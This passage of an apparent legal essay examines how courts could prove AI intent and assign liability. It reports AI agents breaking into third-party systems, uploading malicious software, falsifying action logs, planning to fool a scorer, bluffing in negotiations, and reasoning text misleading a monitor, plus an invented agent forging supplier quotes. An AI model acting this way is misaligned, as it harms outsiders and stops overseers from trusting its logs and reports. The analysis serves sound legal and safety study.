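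### Training records and prompts

Training records can show a human choice more clearly than any examination of the model can. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes one such choice. Anthropic trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with some practice tasks that were impossible to finish, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure, and another version without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python code, during a security test. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

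A plaintiff could use this in a negligence claim, because Anthropic had a version that turned out to be safer and picked the more convenient one. It is weaker evidence of recklessness, since at the time the company had little evidence that the tasks helped and some sign that they made the model lazy.

A reward record shows what behaviour training encouraged, which may be behaviour nobody wanted. OpenAI's agents, for example, earned rewards for getting round the limits of their environment. The record suggests a guilty state of mind only if someone noticed that behaviour and kept rewarding it.

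Some developers also publish a specification of how they want their models to behave. This makes it harder to argue that the company wanted its model to do something the specification forbids. But the specification can also be used against the company, because a rule against breaking into computers shows that the company foresaw that a model might try.

Prompts need equally careful reading. METR reports that OpenAI instructed its agents to attack each target through one specified weakness. This is evidence that OpenAI didn't ask for the break-in at Hugging Face, although the instruction was probably meant to keep the test fair rather than to protect third parties. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

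The prompt also affects how far a test result applies elsewhere. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI found its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. An alarming result from a test without them may therefore be a poor guide to how the public product behaves.

Test results are good evidence of what a developer knew if the test came before the incident. Anthropic simulated a badly configured hacking exercise, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. A developer that released a model after seeing that figure would have trouble denying that it knew of the risk, but Anthropic ran the simulation after its incidents. The figure is also hard to interpret because in every harmful run the model had written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true of the simulation.

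### Ashton's definitions in a worked example

An expert who says that a system intended a result needs a definition of intent that doesn't require a human mind. Ashton adapts three such definitions from criminal law. Let a be the system's action and X = x the result.

- **Direct intent:** the system could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer X = x, estimates that a can cause it, and aims at it. The chance needn't be high. P(X = x | a) > 0 is enough, so an assassin who tries a very long shot still intends to kill.
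- **Means-end intent:** the system directly intends some further result Y = y, and a causes X = x as a necessary step towards it. Ashton treats this as equivalent to direct intent.
- **Oblique intent:** the system intends Y = y, and by its own estimate X = x is an almost certain side effect of the action or of its success. In symbols, P(X = x | a) ≈ 1 or P(X = x | a, Y = y) ≈ 1. The definition excludes cases where the system is trying to prevent X = x, such as a surgical robot operating on a patient who will probably die.

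The word "aims" is difficult to apply to systems without readable desires. For these, Ashton suggests supposing that action a could no longer produce X = x. If the system would then choose a different action, a′, it was aiming at X = x.

In the café example, the owner asked an AI agent to find out what her coffee supplier charges a competitor. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for the price list, receives a small penalty for its effort, and has three options.

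| Action | Chance of getting the prices | Cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Log in with an employee's password** | 90% | 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| **Search public pages** | 20% | 1 | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 |
| **Give up** | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Logging in also locks the employee out of her account 98% of the time, which doesn't affect the score.

The agent logs in. If logging in couldn't produce the prices, it would score −2 and the agent would search public pages instead, so the agent's aim is to get the prices. It also intends to enter the account, because that is a necessary step. The lockout is neither an aim nor a means, because the agent would still log in if the lockout were impossible. But a lockout with a 98% chance of happening is almost certain, so the agent obliquely intends it. If the chance were 30%, the agent would not obliquely intend the lockout, and a person who took the same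 risk would be at most reckless.

Ashton's definition is sometimes wider than the Model Penal Code's "practically certain". Suppose the login works only 40% of the time, and the lockout happens whenever it works and never otherwise. Logging in still scores best, at 2 points. A 40% chance isn't practical certainty, so a person who logged in wouldn't knowingly cause the lockout under the Code. Ashton would still count the lockout as intended because it is certain if the agent succeeds.

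Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), suppose that the agent would get a result whatever it did, rather than taking the result away, and ask whether some other action would then be at least as good. If the agent had a 90% chance of receiving the prices whatever it did, giving up would score 9, which beats 7, so it logged in for the prices. If the employee were going to be locked out anyway, logging in would still be the best choice, so the agent didn't intend the lockout. They assess foreseen side effects separately, as a matter of blame. Their test of intention fits "purpose" in the Code, while Ashton's oblique intent is closer to intent in tort.

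The accounts also disagree when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Suppose the login would produce the supplier's customer list along with the prices, for another 10 points. Logging in now scores 16. It would still score 7 without the prices, so the agent would still log in, and it would also log in without the customer list. Ashton's test therefore implies that it aimed at neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can instead suppose that the agent gets both results even if it gives up. Giving up would then score 18, so they conclude that the agent intended both. That is the better answer, since a burglar who comes for the cash and the jewellery intends to take both.

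These calculations need a table of scores and probabilities, and a language model doesn't contain one that an expert can read directly. The reward from training isn't a substitute, since the model may have learned to pursue something else. Ashton accepts that some algorithms never predict the results of their actions.

The definitions can still guide experiments. Ashton describes a self-taught trading program that cancels nearly all its orders. The cancellations alone don't prove spoofing, because the program may place each order to have it filled and then change course. Better evidence would be that the program counts a filled order as a failure. Whether the owner is liable for what the program intended is a separate question, which Ashton leaves to the courts.

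### What persistence proves

Courts often infer purpose from persistence, as with the man who cuts the wire mesh over his neighbour's drain. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents persist in a similar way. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to set up a small web server with a login system and sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked file permissions, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command. It tried other routes, sometimes in a different programming language, and never switched to an easier task, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when all four faults were present, apparently because small repairs wouldn't work and it had to start again.

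In their other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached agreement every time. One had instructions to keep the cost down and get the source code, the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. During the talks they made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions, though nobody had told them to bluff. Gervais and Nay call this misrepresentation consistent but give no rate for it. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so somebody should repeat them before a court relies on them.

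A person's persistence is good evidence of purpose because people have other things to do, and most would have given up on finding the mesh. A system trained to finish tasks will try to get round most obstacles whether the task is innocent or criminal, so a juror can infer much less from its persistence.

The result an agent kept working towards is more informative. An agent that keeps trying to build a server through 50 sabotaged trials is, in Ashton's sense, aiming to build it. The fact that it was optimising doesn't rule this out, because choosing actions for their results is roughly what the definition requires. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a system that never plans ahead can act with intent, just as people do things intentionally out of habit. But an agent that intends to build a server doesn't necessarily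 intend the damage it does on the way. To test whether it does, an expert has to change the damage and see whether the agent changes course.

Persistence can also result from a technical fault. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a faulty set-up prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine. If the log omitted the failed attempts to quit, the model would look determined to continue.

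Anthropic also inserted reminders of the task's limits into the record of Mythos 5's run and restarted the model from there. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last item in the record, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Its earlier steps were apparently part of the reason it kept going.

Gervais and Nay mainly use their results against deployers. If a company knows that agents bluff and sends one to negotiate anyway, it can hardly call the bluff an accident. This argument works only if someone at the company knew that agents bluff, and publication of the results alone doesn't prove that. The same is true of Byrd's trading simulations.

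### Plans and reasons in reasoning text

A model's reasoning text can leave out part of why it did something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

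Both models are now old, and a model can use a hint without writing much down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They found that a model had much more trouble hiding a harmful plan from a monitor when it needed written reasoning to work out the plan.

A break-in that takes several days is that kind of task. If an agent writes out a plan to steal a password and then steals it, the text is fairly good evidence of what it was doing. The lack of a written plan is poor evidence that the agent had no plan. Even when a written plan is accurate, the agent's explanation of why it thought the plan was acceptable may be unreliable.

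### Anthropic's search for its models' reasons

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributed the attacks to the models' mistaken belief that the targets were part of a simulation, because the models had often written this. In September the company withdrew the claim and conceded that it shouldn't have relied solely on what Claude "said it believed".

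For the new assessment, its researchers stopped the recorded runs at various points and asked the model questions. They also edited the record and restarted the model to see what it would do. On Mythos 5, the results don't fit an honest mistake very well:

- They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.
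- Soon after it settled on uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.
- It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came with a promise that its operators wouldn't read the reply, and in 13% otherwise.
- Just before the decision to upload, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before.
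- When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

A person who behaved like this, stopping only when harm to strangers was nearly certain, would look reckless. Anthropic also uses the word "recklessness", but to mean a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. That definition doesn't require the awareness that criminal law requires. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

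Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. So the model seems to have been mistaken about whether it had permission, which the hacking statutes depend on, rather than about whether the company was real.

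Opus 4.7's own answers about whether it had authorisation are almost useless as evidence, because a lawyer could get either answer by choosing the question. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none.

Another result casts doubt on using a single log to prove a disposition. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, and seemed to be acting on conscience. When the researchers restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns.

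The restarts also have weaknesses. The researchers began them in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, another Claude model simulated the internet in the longer ones, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic's staff sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Still, comparing two versions of the same moment gives much better evidence than the model's own explanation, and it comes close to the test Ashton proposed.

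The reasoning text misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors as well as its staff. When the company ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about half with the reasoning removed. The talk of a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless, and it might mislead a jury too.

### Readings of internal activity

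Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity. Its main tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a paragraph of English. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 steps, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool produced a description that treated the environment as real. Another tool measures how closely the activity resembles what normally comes before a given word. It detected activity associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where the model was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions) than in similar text (8.2%).

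This evidence is intriguing but weak. The autoencoder can make things up. To interpret the 19% figure, a juror would need to know how often the tool produces the same phrase when a model really is in a simulation and treats it as one. Some readings described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which sounds damning, but the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the tool may simply have summarised the text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

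The company describes both tools as "challenging to confidently interpret". It trusts the model's reasoning text and answers to questions more than either tool, because researchers have more experience with them. It gives a reading more weight when both tools point to similar concepts. A reading can still help a developer looking for problems, because a person can check whatever it flags, but a prosecutor trying to prove what a model "really thought" has no such check.

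### Who reviewed OpenAI's agents

Two reviews of the Hugging Face break-in appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one and says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the break-in. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote the other. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside review is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

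OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete their security tests, according to Axios. But outside reviewers found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the "flags" that prove a successful attack, and could have submitted them and passed. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. METR found that the most common reason they gave for joining the break-in at Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

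The agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. That supports LASST's allegation about what the agents knew, but not its allegation about OpenAI's staff.

Action logs can be unreliable. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found a way to run one command while the record showed another. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of this method but couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents made little effort to alter their reasoning text, and the reviewers weren't sure why.

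OpenAI controlled much of what the reviewers saw. The reviewers spent six days on its premises and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, could remove any non-public information, and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers couldn't question the model that had done most of the work, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

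The reviewers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The reviewers admit that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

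The review's main limitation for the lawsuits is that almost everything the reviewers examined was from 7 July or later, whereas both plaintiffs need to show what OpenAI's staff knew before the tests resumed that day. OpenAI left its handling of alignment incidents during training to a separate review. OpenAI's published report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning.

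Anthropic wrote its own assessment too, but it released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that run. They can't repeat the readings of the model's internals without access to the model. Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. Those terms are much closer to what a plaintiff's expert would want.

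### Getting the evidence into court

In a US federal court, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts accept it and how often it goes wrong. Anthropic's restarts would do fairly well, because another expert could repeat them with the same model and because they compare results with and without a change. The autoencoder would do badly until someone measures its error rate on cases where the answer is known.

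A lawyer might prefer to read the reasoning text to the jury without an expert. The rule against hearsay probably wouldn't prevent this, because it covers statements by people. But the lawyer would still have to authenticate the text, which for the output of a computer process can mean showing that the process produces an accurate result. A log can accurately record what a model wrote even when the model's explanation is wrong, and a judge should make sure jurors understand the difference. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony even when no expert presents it.

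To check this evidence by repeating an experiment, the other side needs the exact version of the model, its settings, the full transcripts and the instructions for any AI graders. A company will object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and users' conversations. Courts can address both concerns by limiting who sees the material. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to publishers suing it over copyright.

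If a company loses logs it had a duty to keep, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage. But the judge can tell jurors to presume the logs were unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company may also withhold tests its lawyers commissioned, as Workday did with its bias data.

Plaintiffs should also ask for less technical records, such as access logs and staff messages. Most transcript systems can record who opened which file and when, and staff discuss alarming results in their messages. If an engineer opened a transcript on 26 June and wrote to a colleague "it's on somebody else's server again", a jury could understand what she knew without an expert's help.

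## Five proposals for filling the gap, tested on one set of facts

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to hold someone responsible for harm that an AI system caused and nobody intended. An invented case makes them easier to compare.

A chain of bakeries uses an AI agent to buy its ingredients. The purchasing manager types "cut our costs by 10% this quarter". The agent e-mails a flour mill to say that a rival has offered flour at 72 cents a kilo, and attaches the rival's quote. The agent made up both the offer and the quote. It does the same to four other suppliers. The mill drops its price from 80 cents to 72 on a contract for a million kilos, which costs it $80,000. Months later, the mill's sales director meets the rival's at a trade fair and learns the truth. Nobody at the chain, or at the company that developed the agent, asked for false quotes or read the e-mails.

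### If a human buyer had lied

The mill can probably cancel the contract. American law generally allows this when a material misrepresentation induced the agreement, even if the misrepresentation was innocent. But most of the flour has already been baked into bread, so the mill would rather have damages.

A human buyer who invented the quote would be liable for fraud. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly made up a rival's offer to get a higher rent. Employer liability, or respondeat superior, would make the bakery pay too, even if it had trained the buyer well and told her never to lie.

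This rule doesn't cover AI models because they are not employees, as Gabriel Weil argued about OpenAI's agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* supports his argument because it treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The false quote is therefore the bakery's own statement, as it would be if a faulty printer had produced it, but there is no employee whose guilty mind the law could attribute to the bakery.

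The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* adds a second difficulty. An employer is liable only if the employee has committed a civil wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one because it has no legal duties to break.

Lior (2024) is more optimistic in *Holding AI Accountable* and counts employer liability among the doctrines that AI has not displaced. A court could extend the rule by analogy, but it would be making new law.

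A negligence claim might fail even if the mill proved that the bakery had been careless. The mill lost only money, and American law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident. Courts make an exception for careless misstatements in business, but they differ on how far it goes.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two methods that courts already apply to people. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a claim normally requires proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would instead ask whether the people who design, maintain and use the program acted reasonably.

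They argue that the law requires a guilty mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman*, for example, the Supreme Court worried that a lower standard would make people afraid to speak. A program has no such freedom, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence it.

The two methods lead to different results in the flour case. Under the first, the agent intended the mill to be deceived, because a supplier who sees a lower quote will foreseeably cut its price. The bakery would then pay as it would for a lying employee. Under the second, the mill has to prove that the bakery or the developer was careless, perhaps because neither tested the agent on simulated suppliers or neither added a simple check that every quote the agent cites exists in its inbox. If they did both and the agent still lied, the mill gets nothing.

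Ayres and Balkin choose the second method for defamation, comparing a language model to a badly designed product. But they also say that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. The second method would give a careful bakery that advantage, because the bakery would have had to pay for a human buyer's lie however well it supervised her. Their principle therefore supports the first method here.

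Objective standards also obscure moral distinctions. One manager may have forgotten to test the agent, while another chose it because she had heard that it bluffs. If reasonable care is the only test, both were careless. Ayres and Balkin can reply that a human user's own intentions still count. For example, they would find actual malice if someone designed a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true. By the same reasoning, the second manager would be liable for fraud.

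That reply is good enough for damages but not for criminal charges. Ayres and Balkin include criminal law among the fields where AI's lack of intentions causes trouble, yet both their worked examples, defamation and copyright, are civil. Their argument about freedom gives no reason to convict the manager without a guilty mind, because she, unlike the software, is afraid of prison. Bathaee's sliding scale has the same weakness.

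### Five factors

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, depending on five factors.

| Factor | What makes the conduct look more intentional | The flour case |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy and initiative** | The system chooses its own methods | Strong, as the manager set only a target |
| **Goal persistence** | It adapts to obstacles and keeps going | Strong if it invented the quote after the mill refused an honest request |
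| **Inducement of reliance** | Its design leads people to trust it | Fairly strong if it writes as the bakery's buyer |
| **Opacity** | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Depends on the logs |
| **Deployment context** | It works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | Weak, as both sides are businesses |

The responsibility then goes to humans. Developers answer for the training and objectives, deployers for the safeguards and the setting, and users for how they rely on the system. Gervais and Nay would apply employer liability by analogy, and they argue that a broad instruction widens it, just as a broad job description widens an employer's liability for an employee. On that argument, an instruction as broad as "Cut our costs" would widen the liability here.

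The mill could therefore sue the bakery for fraud. It would have to prove that the quote was false, that the mill relied on it, and that the factors justify treating the lie as intentional, but not that anyone at the bakery knew. A criminal court could look at the same e-mails and find no intent.

The factors aren't weighted, so two judges could easily disagree about the same agent. Opacity is also an odd sign of intent, because being unable to explain why the agent wrote the quote doesn't make it more likely that the agent was trying to deceive. Opacity is a better reason to require the bakery to explain the quote, and Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system and can't reconstruct what it did.

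In criminal cases the proposal relies on recklessness, which may discourage testing. A bakery that repeats the paper's negotiation experiment and sees its agent bluff knows of the risk. If it had never tested, it could say it hadn't thought of the risk.

Their answer is wilful blindness, under which a company that refuses to run an available test may count as knowing what the test would have shown. That would work against a developer whose engineers proposed the test and were told to drop it. It works less well against a baker who has never heard of stress-testing software and had no suspicion to confirm, so small deployers still have little incentive to test.

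### Legal duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. An agent would become a "legal actor", their term for something that can act and break the law but need not have any rights. This would reverse the position of beings such as infants, whom the law protects without imposing duties on them. They accept that people should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could see that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

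They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users would benefit. In this case, the agent should have told the manager that it couldn't get the price down honestly.

Many legal duties mention a mental state, and Ayres and Balkin deny that AI programs have intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways round this, including a parallel offence marked with an asterisk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who makes a false written statement to obtain property commits a crime if they know it is false or are reckless about whether it is. An AI agent would commit "deceptive business practice*" if it made such a statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The mill's lawyer could prove this with the e-mail and the agent's records, which contain no quote from the rival.

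They also suggest that an agent might count as knowing any information it received as input. That rule is too crude. Suppose the rival really had offered 72 cents, but the offer had expired, and the expiry date was on page nine of an attachment. The agent would count as knowing the date, even though its mistake might be one any busy buyer would make.

When an AI agent forges a document, a court can decide the case without a theory of machine minds, so the objection that all this invents a fictional mind is fair but matters less than it seems. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may be little more than a plan or a disposition to bring something about, and that courts already attribute mental states to companies because it is useful. They also say they are not committed to any one method.

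Finding that the agent broke the law doesn't get the mill its money, since the agent has none. O'Keefe and colleagues list several duties that a legislature could impose on people, and the choice among them decides the case:

- If developers must take reasonable care to make their agents law-following, the mill has to prove that the developer was careless.
- If anyone who deploys an agent that isn't law-following is strictly liable, the mill has to prove only that this agent wasn't.
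- If only those who knowingly use such an agent are liable, the bakery escapes, because it didn't know.

They would also consider extending negligence to purely financial losses when an AI agent acts unlawfully, which would remove the mill's main difficulty.

Employer liability is another route. The Institute for Law & AI points out that once the agent has a duty of its own, it can commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. But a legislature or court would still have to decide that the bakery is liable for the agent as it would be for an employee.

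A simpler alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 that takes this approach. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to outsiders if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the comparison will fit less well as agents copy themselves or negotiate with hundreds of people at once. It fits here, because a human buyer could have sent the same five e-mails.

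O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that lawsuits alone will be enough, partly because some companies couldn't pay. The bakery can probably pay $80,000. But if 10,000 customers of a small developer each had an agent that did the same damage, the total would be $800 million. O'Keefe and colleagues would require tests before deployment for high-stakes uses. They are most confident about this for government agents and unsure how far it should apply to private companies.

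### Prosecuting the agent

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider going further and convicting the AI system. They focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it and no human is criminally at fault. The false quotes would qualify if nobody at either company had been reckless.

A conviction might make other developers and owners more careful, since they could lose a valuable system. It would also publicly condemn the fraud. A court would still need to find a guilty mind, or do without one, and Abbott and Sarch examine three ways to do this.

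The law could attribute a human's mental state to the AI, as courts do with companies, but in the flour case no human had the necessary state of mind. A legislature could instead create offences for AI systems that require no mental state. Convicting a blameless person is unjust, but an AI system doesn't obviously have the same claim to fairness.

The third proposal is to define intention for machines. A court would ask whether the agent directed its behaviour towards a result and adjusted when something got in the way. This test resembles Ashton's definitions. Suppose the mill had replied to the agent's first e-mail by asking to see the rival's quote, and the agent had then forged one. That would be good evidence that the agent was trying to make the mill believe the lie.

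Abbott and Sarch conclude that the case for punishing AI is coherent but the drawbacks are too great. A court can convict only a legal person, so AI systems would need some form of personhood. Even if that brought only duties at first, rights might follow, as happened with American corporations, which now have constitutional protection for their political speech. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI systems duties without rights, which carries some of the same risk. They admit in a footnote that once AI agents become important, people may be tempted to give them rights.

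A European Parliament report suggested in 2017 that robots might have an "electronic personality" for the purposes of civil liability. More than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea.

Personhood could also shield companies. The bakery could hand over the convicted agent for deletion, subscribe to another the next morning, and leave the mill $80,000 short. Gabriel Hallevy, probably the best-known supporter of punishing AI, argues that courts already convict companies, which have no minds either. But a fine on a company costs its owners money, and an AI agent owns nothing that a court could take.

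Supporters can answer that the penalty need not fall on the AI, and Abbott and Sarch mention penalties aimed at the people or companies behind it. In that case, convicting the AI is an unnecessary step. Gervais and Nay point out that courts deal with harm done by animals without convicting the animal. When a dog known to be dangerous bites someone, its keeper pays, and the court doesn't have to decide what the dog intended.

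Abbott and Sarch would rather have the law designate a "Responsible Person" for each AI system. For a commercial product this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier, so the developer, not the bakery, would answer for the false quotes. A prosecutor would have to prove that the developer had unreasonably failed to meet a new legal duty to supervise the system. If the company named an individual, that person would have to be an executive, so that the company couldn't use a junior employee as a scapegoat.

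This only partly fits the flour case. The developer can test how the agent negotiates, but it may never learn that a customer has given the agent an aggressive target and stopped reading its e-mails.

They have serious reservations about making the Responsible Person criminally liable without fault, and generally prefer civil liability. In 2019 they observed that there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes. The Hugging Face break-in is now a candidate. They would probably still start with a damages claim.

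### Liability without fault

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would extend strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities to frontier AI. These activities remain risky even when people take reasonable care, and those who engage in them have to pay for any resulting damage, however careful they were. His examples are someone who blasts with dynamite and someone whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand.

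In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil argued that courts examine too little of a defendant's conduct in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a smaller car would have been enough. In the flour case, a court would likewise ask whether the bakery had tested its agent, but probably not whether the bakery needed software that negotiates without supervision. Weil thinks product liability doesn't help much, because the usual test for a defective design also depends on what was reasonable.

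Under strict liability, the mill would only have to prove that the agent's lie caused its loss and that the loss came from the risk that makes the activity dangerous. The mill could sue the developer if training the model was abnormally dangerous, and the bakery if using it was. Porcaro (2026) proposes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the company hosting the model and its user be jointly liable, so the mill could collect the full amount from either.

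The flour case fits the existing rule poorly. Porcaro concedes that the rule has traditionally covered physical harm and not financial loss, and few judges would think buying flour resembles blasting. A legislature could remove both obstacles. Weil has said that courts could apply the rule to some AI systems without legislation, but he doesn't expect them to.

He is mainly worried about catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Suppose a jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion:

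0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

He would divide that $2 billion among the victims as punitive damages, so each would receive an extra $20 million.

The bakery's agent also deceived people to reach a goal, so the mill's lawyer could make the same argument. If the jury put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at one in a hundred million, the mill would get another $10,000. At one in a million, it would get another $1 million. No expert can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator who only has to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile can often tolerate an error that would change the mill's award a hundredfold. Current law is also an obstacle because it allows punitive damages only for malice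 or recklessness.

Critics worry that strict liability would lead developers to abandon AI products that are good for society overall, because a developer would pay for all the harm its product does but receive only part of the benefit. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and that excusing companies from paying for the harm they cause is a badly targeted subsidy. He also says that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. His argument is persuasive for losses like the mill's, which a court can measure. It is weaker for punitive damages based on disasters that didn't happen, because a developer can't easily plan for an award that might be $10,000 or $1 million.

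Strict liability gives the developer a stronger reason to test than negligence does. Suppose the developer could invent a test for $50,000 that would prevent three losses like the mill's, or $240,000 in all. Under strict liability it would have to pay for those losses, so running the test saves it $190,000. Weil expects courts to require only well-established precautions under negligence, so there the developer might skip the test without becoming liable. A bad test result also creates less legal risk under strict liability, because the company owes compensation whether or not it knew of the problem.

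### When the proposals disagree

The mill's prospects depend a good deal on what people at the bakery and the developer did beforehand. The table assumes that legislatures have made the changes each proposal needs, including any to cover financial loss.

| Proposal | Both companies took reasonable care | Nobody tested, despite a warning that the agent bluffs | The manager knew about the false quotes and let them continue |
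|---|---|---|---|
| **Ayres and Balkin** | Bakery pays if courts presume intent; nobody pays if they ask about care | Whoever was careless pays | Bakery pays for fraud |
| **Gervais and Nay** | Bakery probably pays | Bakery pays, and may have been reckless | Bakery pays for fraud |
| **O’Keefe and colleagues** | Depends on which duty the legislature chose | Whoever was careless pays, or whoever deployed the agent | Bakery pays, as it knowingly used a lawbreaking agent |
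| **Abbott and Sarch** | No conviction; perhaps civil liability | Developer, as Responsible Person, may be guilty of negligence | Manager is guilty under existing law |
| **Weil and Porcaro** | Bakery, developer or host pays | The same | The same, perhaps with punitive damages |

Existing law would already be enough in the last column. The proposals mostly agree that some company should answer for the untested agent, though they don't all choose the same company. They mainly disagree about the case where the companies were careful and someone innocent has to bear the loss. If a human buyer had lied, the law would have put that loss on the bakery, which profited from the cheaper flour. It is hard to see why the mill should be worse off because the bakery used software.

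Several proposals can lead to that result. A court could presume that the agent intended to deceive, find that enough of Gervais and Nay's factors were present, or hold the bakery liable because the agent breached a duty of its own. Under strict liability, the court wouldn't need to decide whether there was intent. On any of these grounds, the mill would receive the same $80,000 if it proved that it wouldn't have cut its price anyway.

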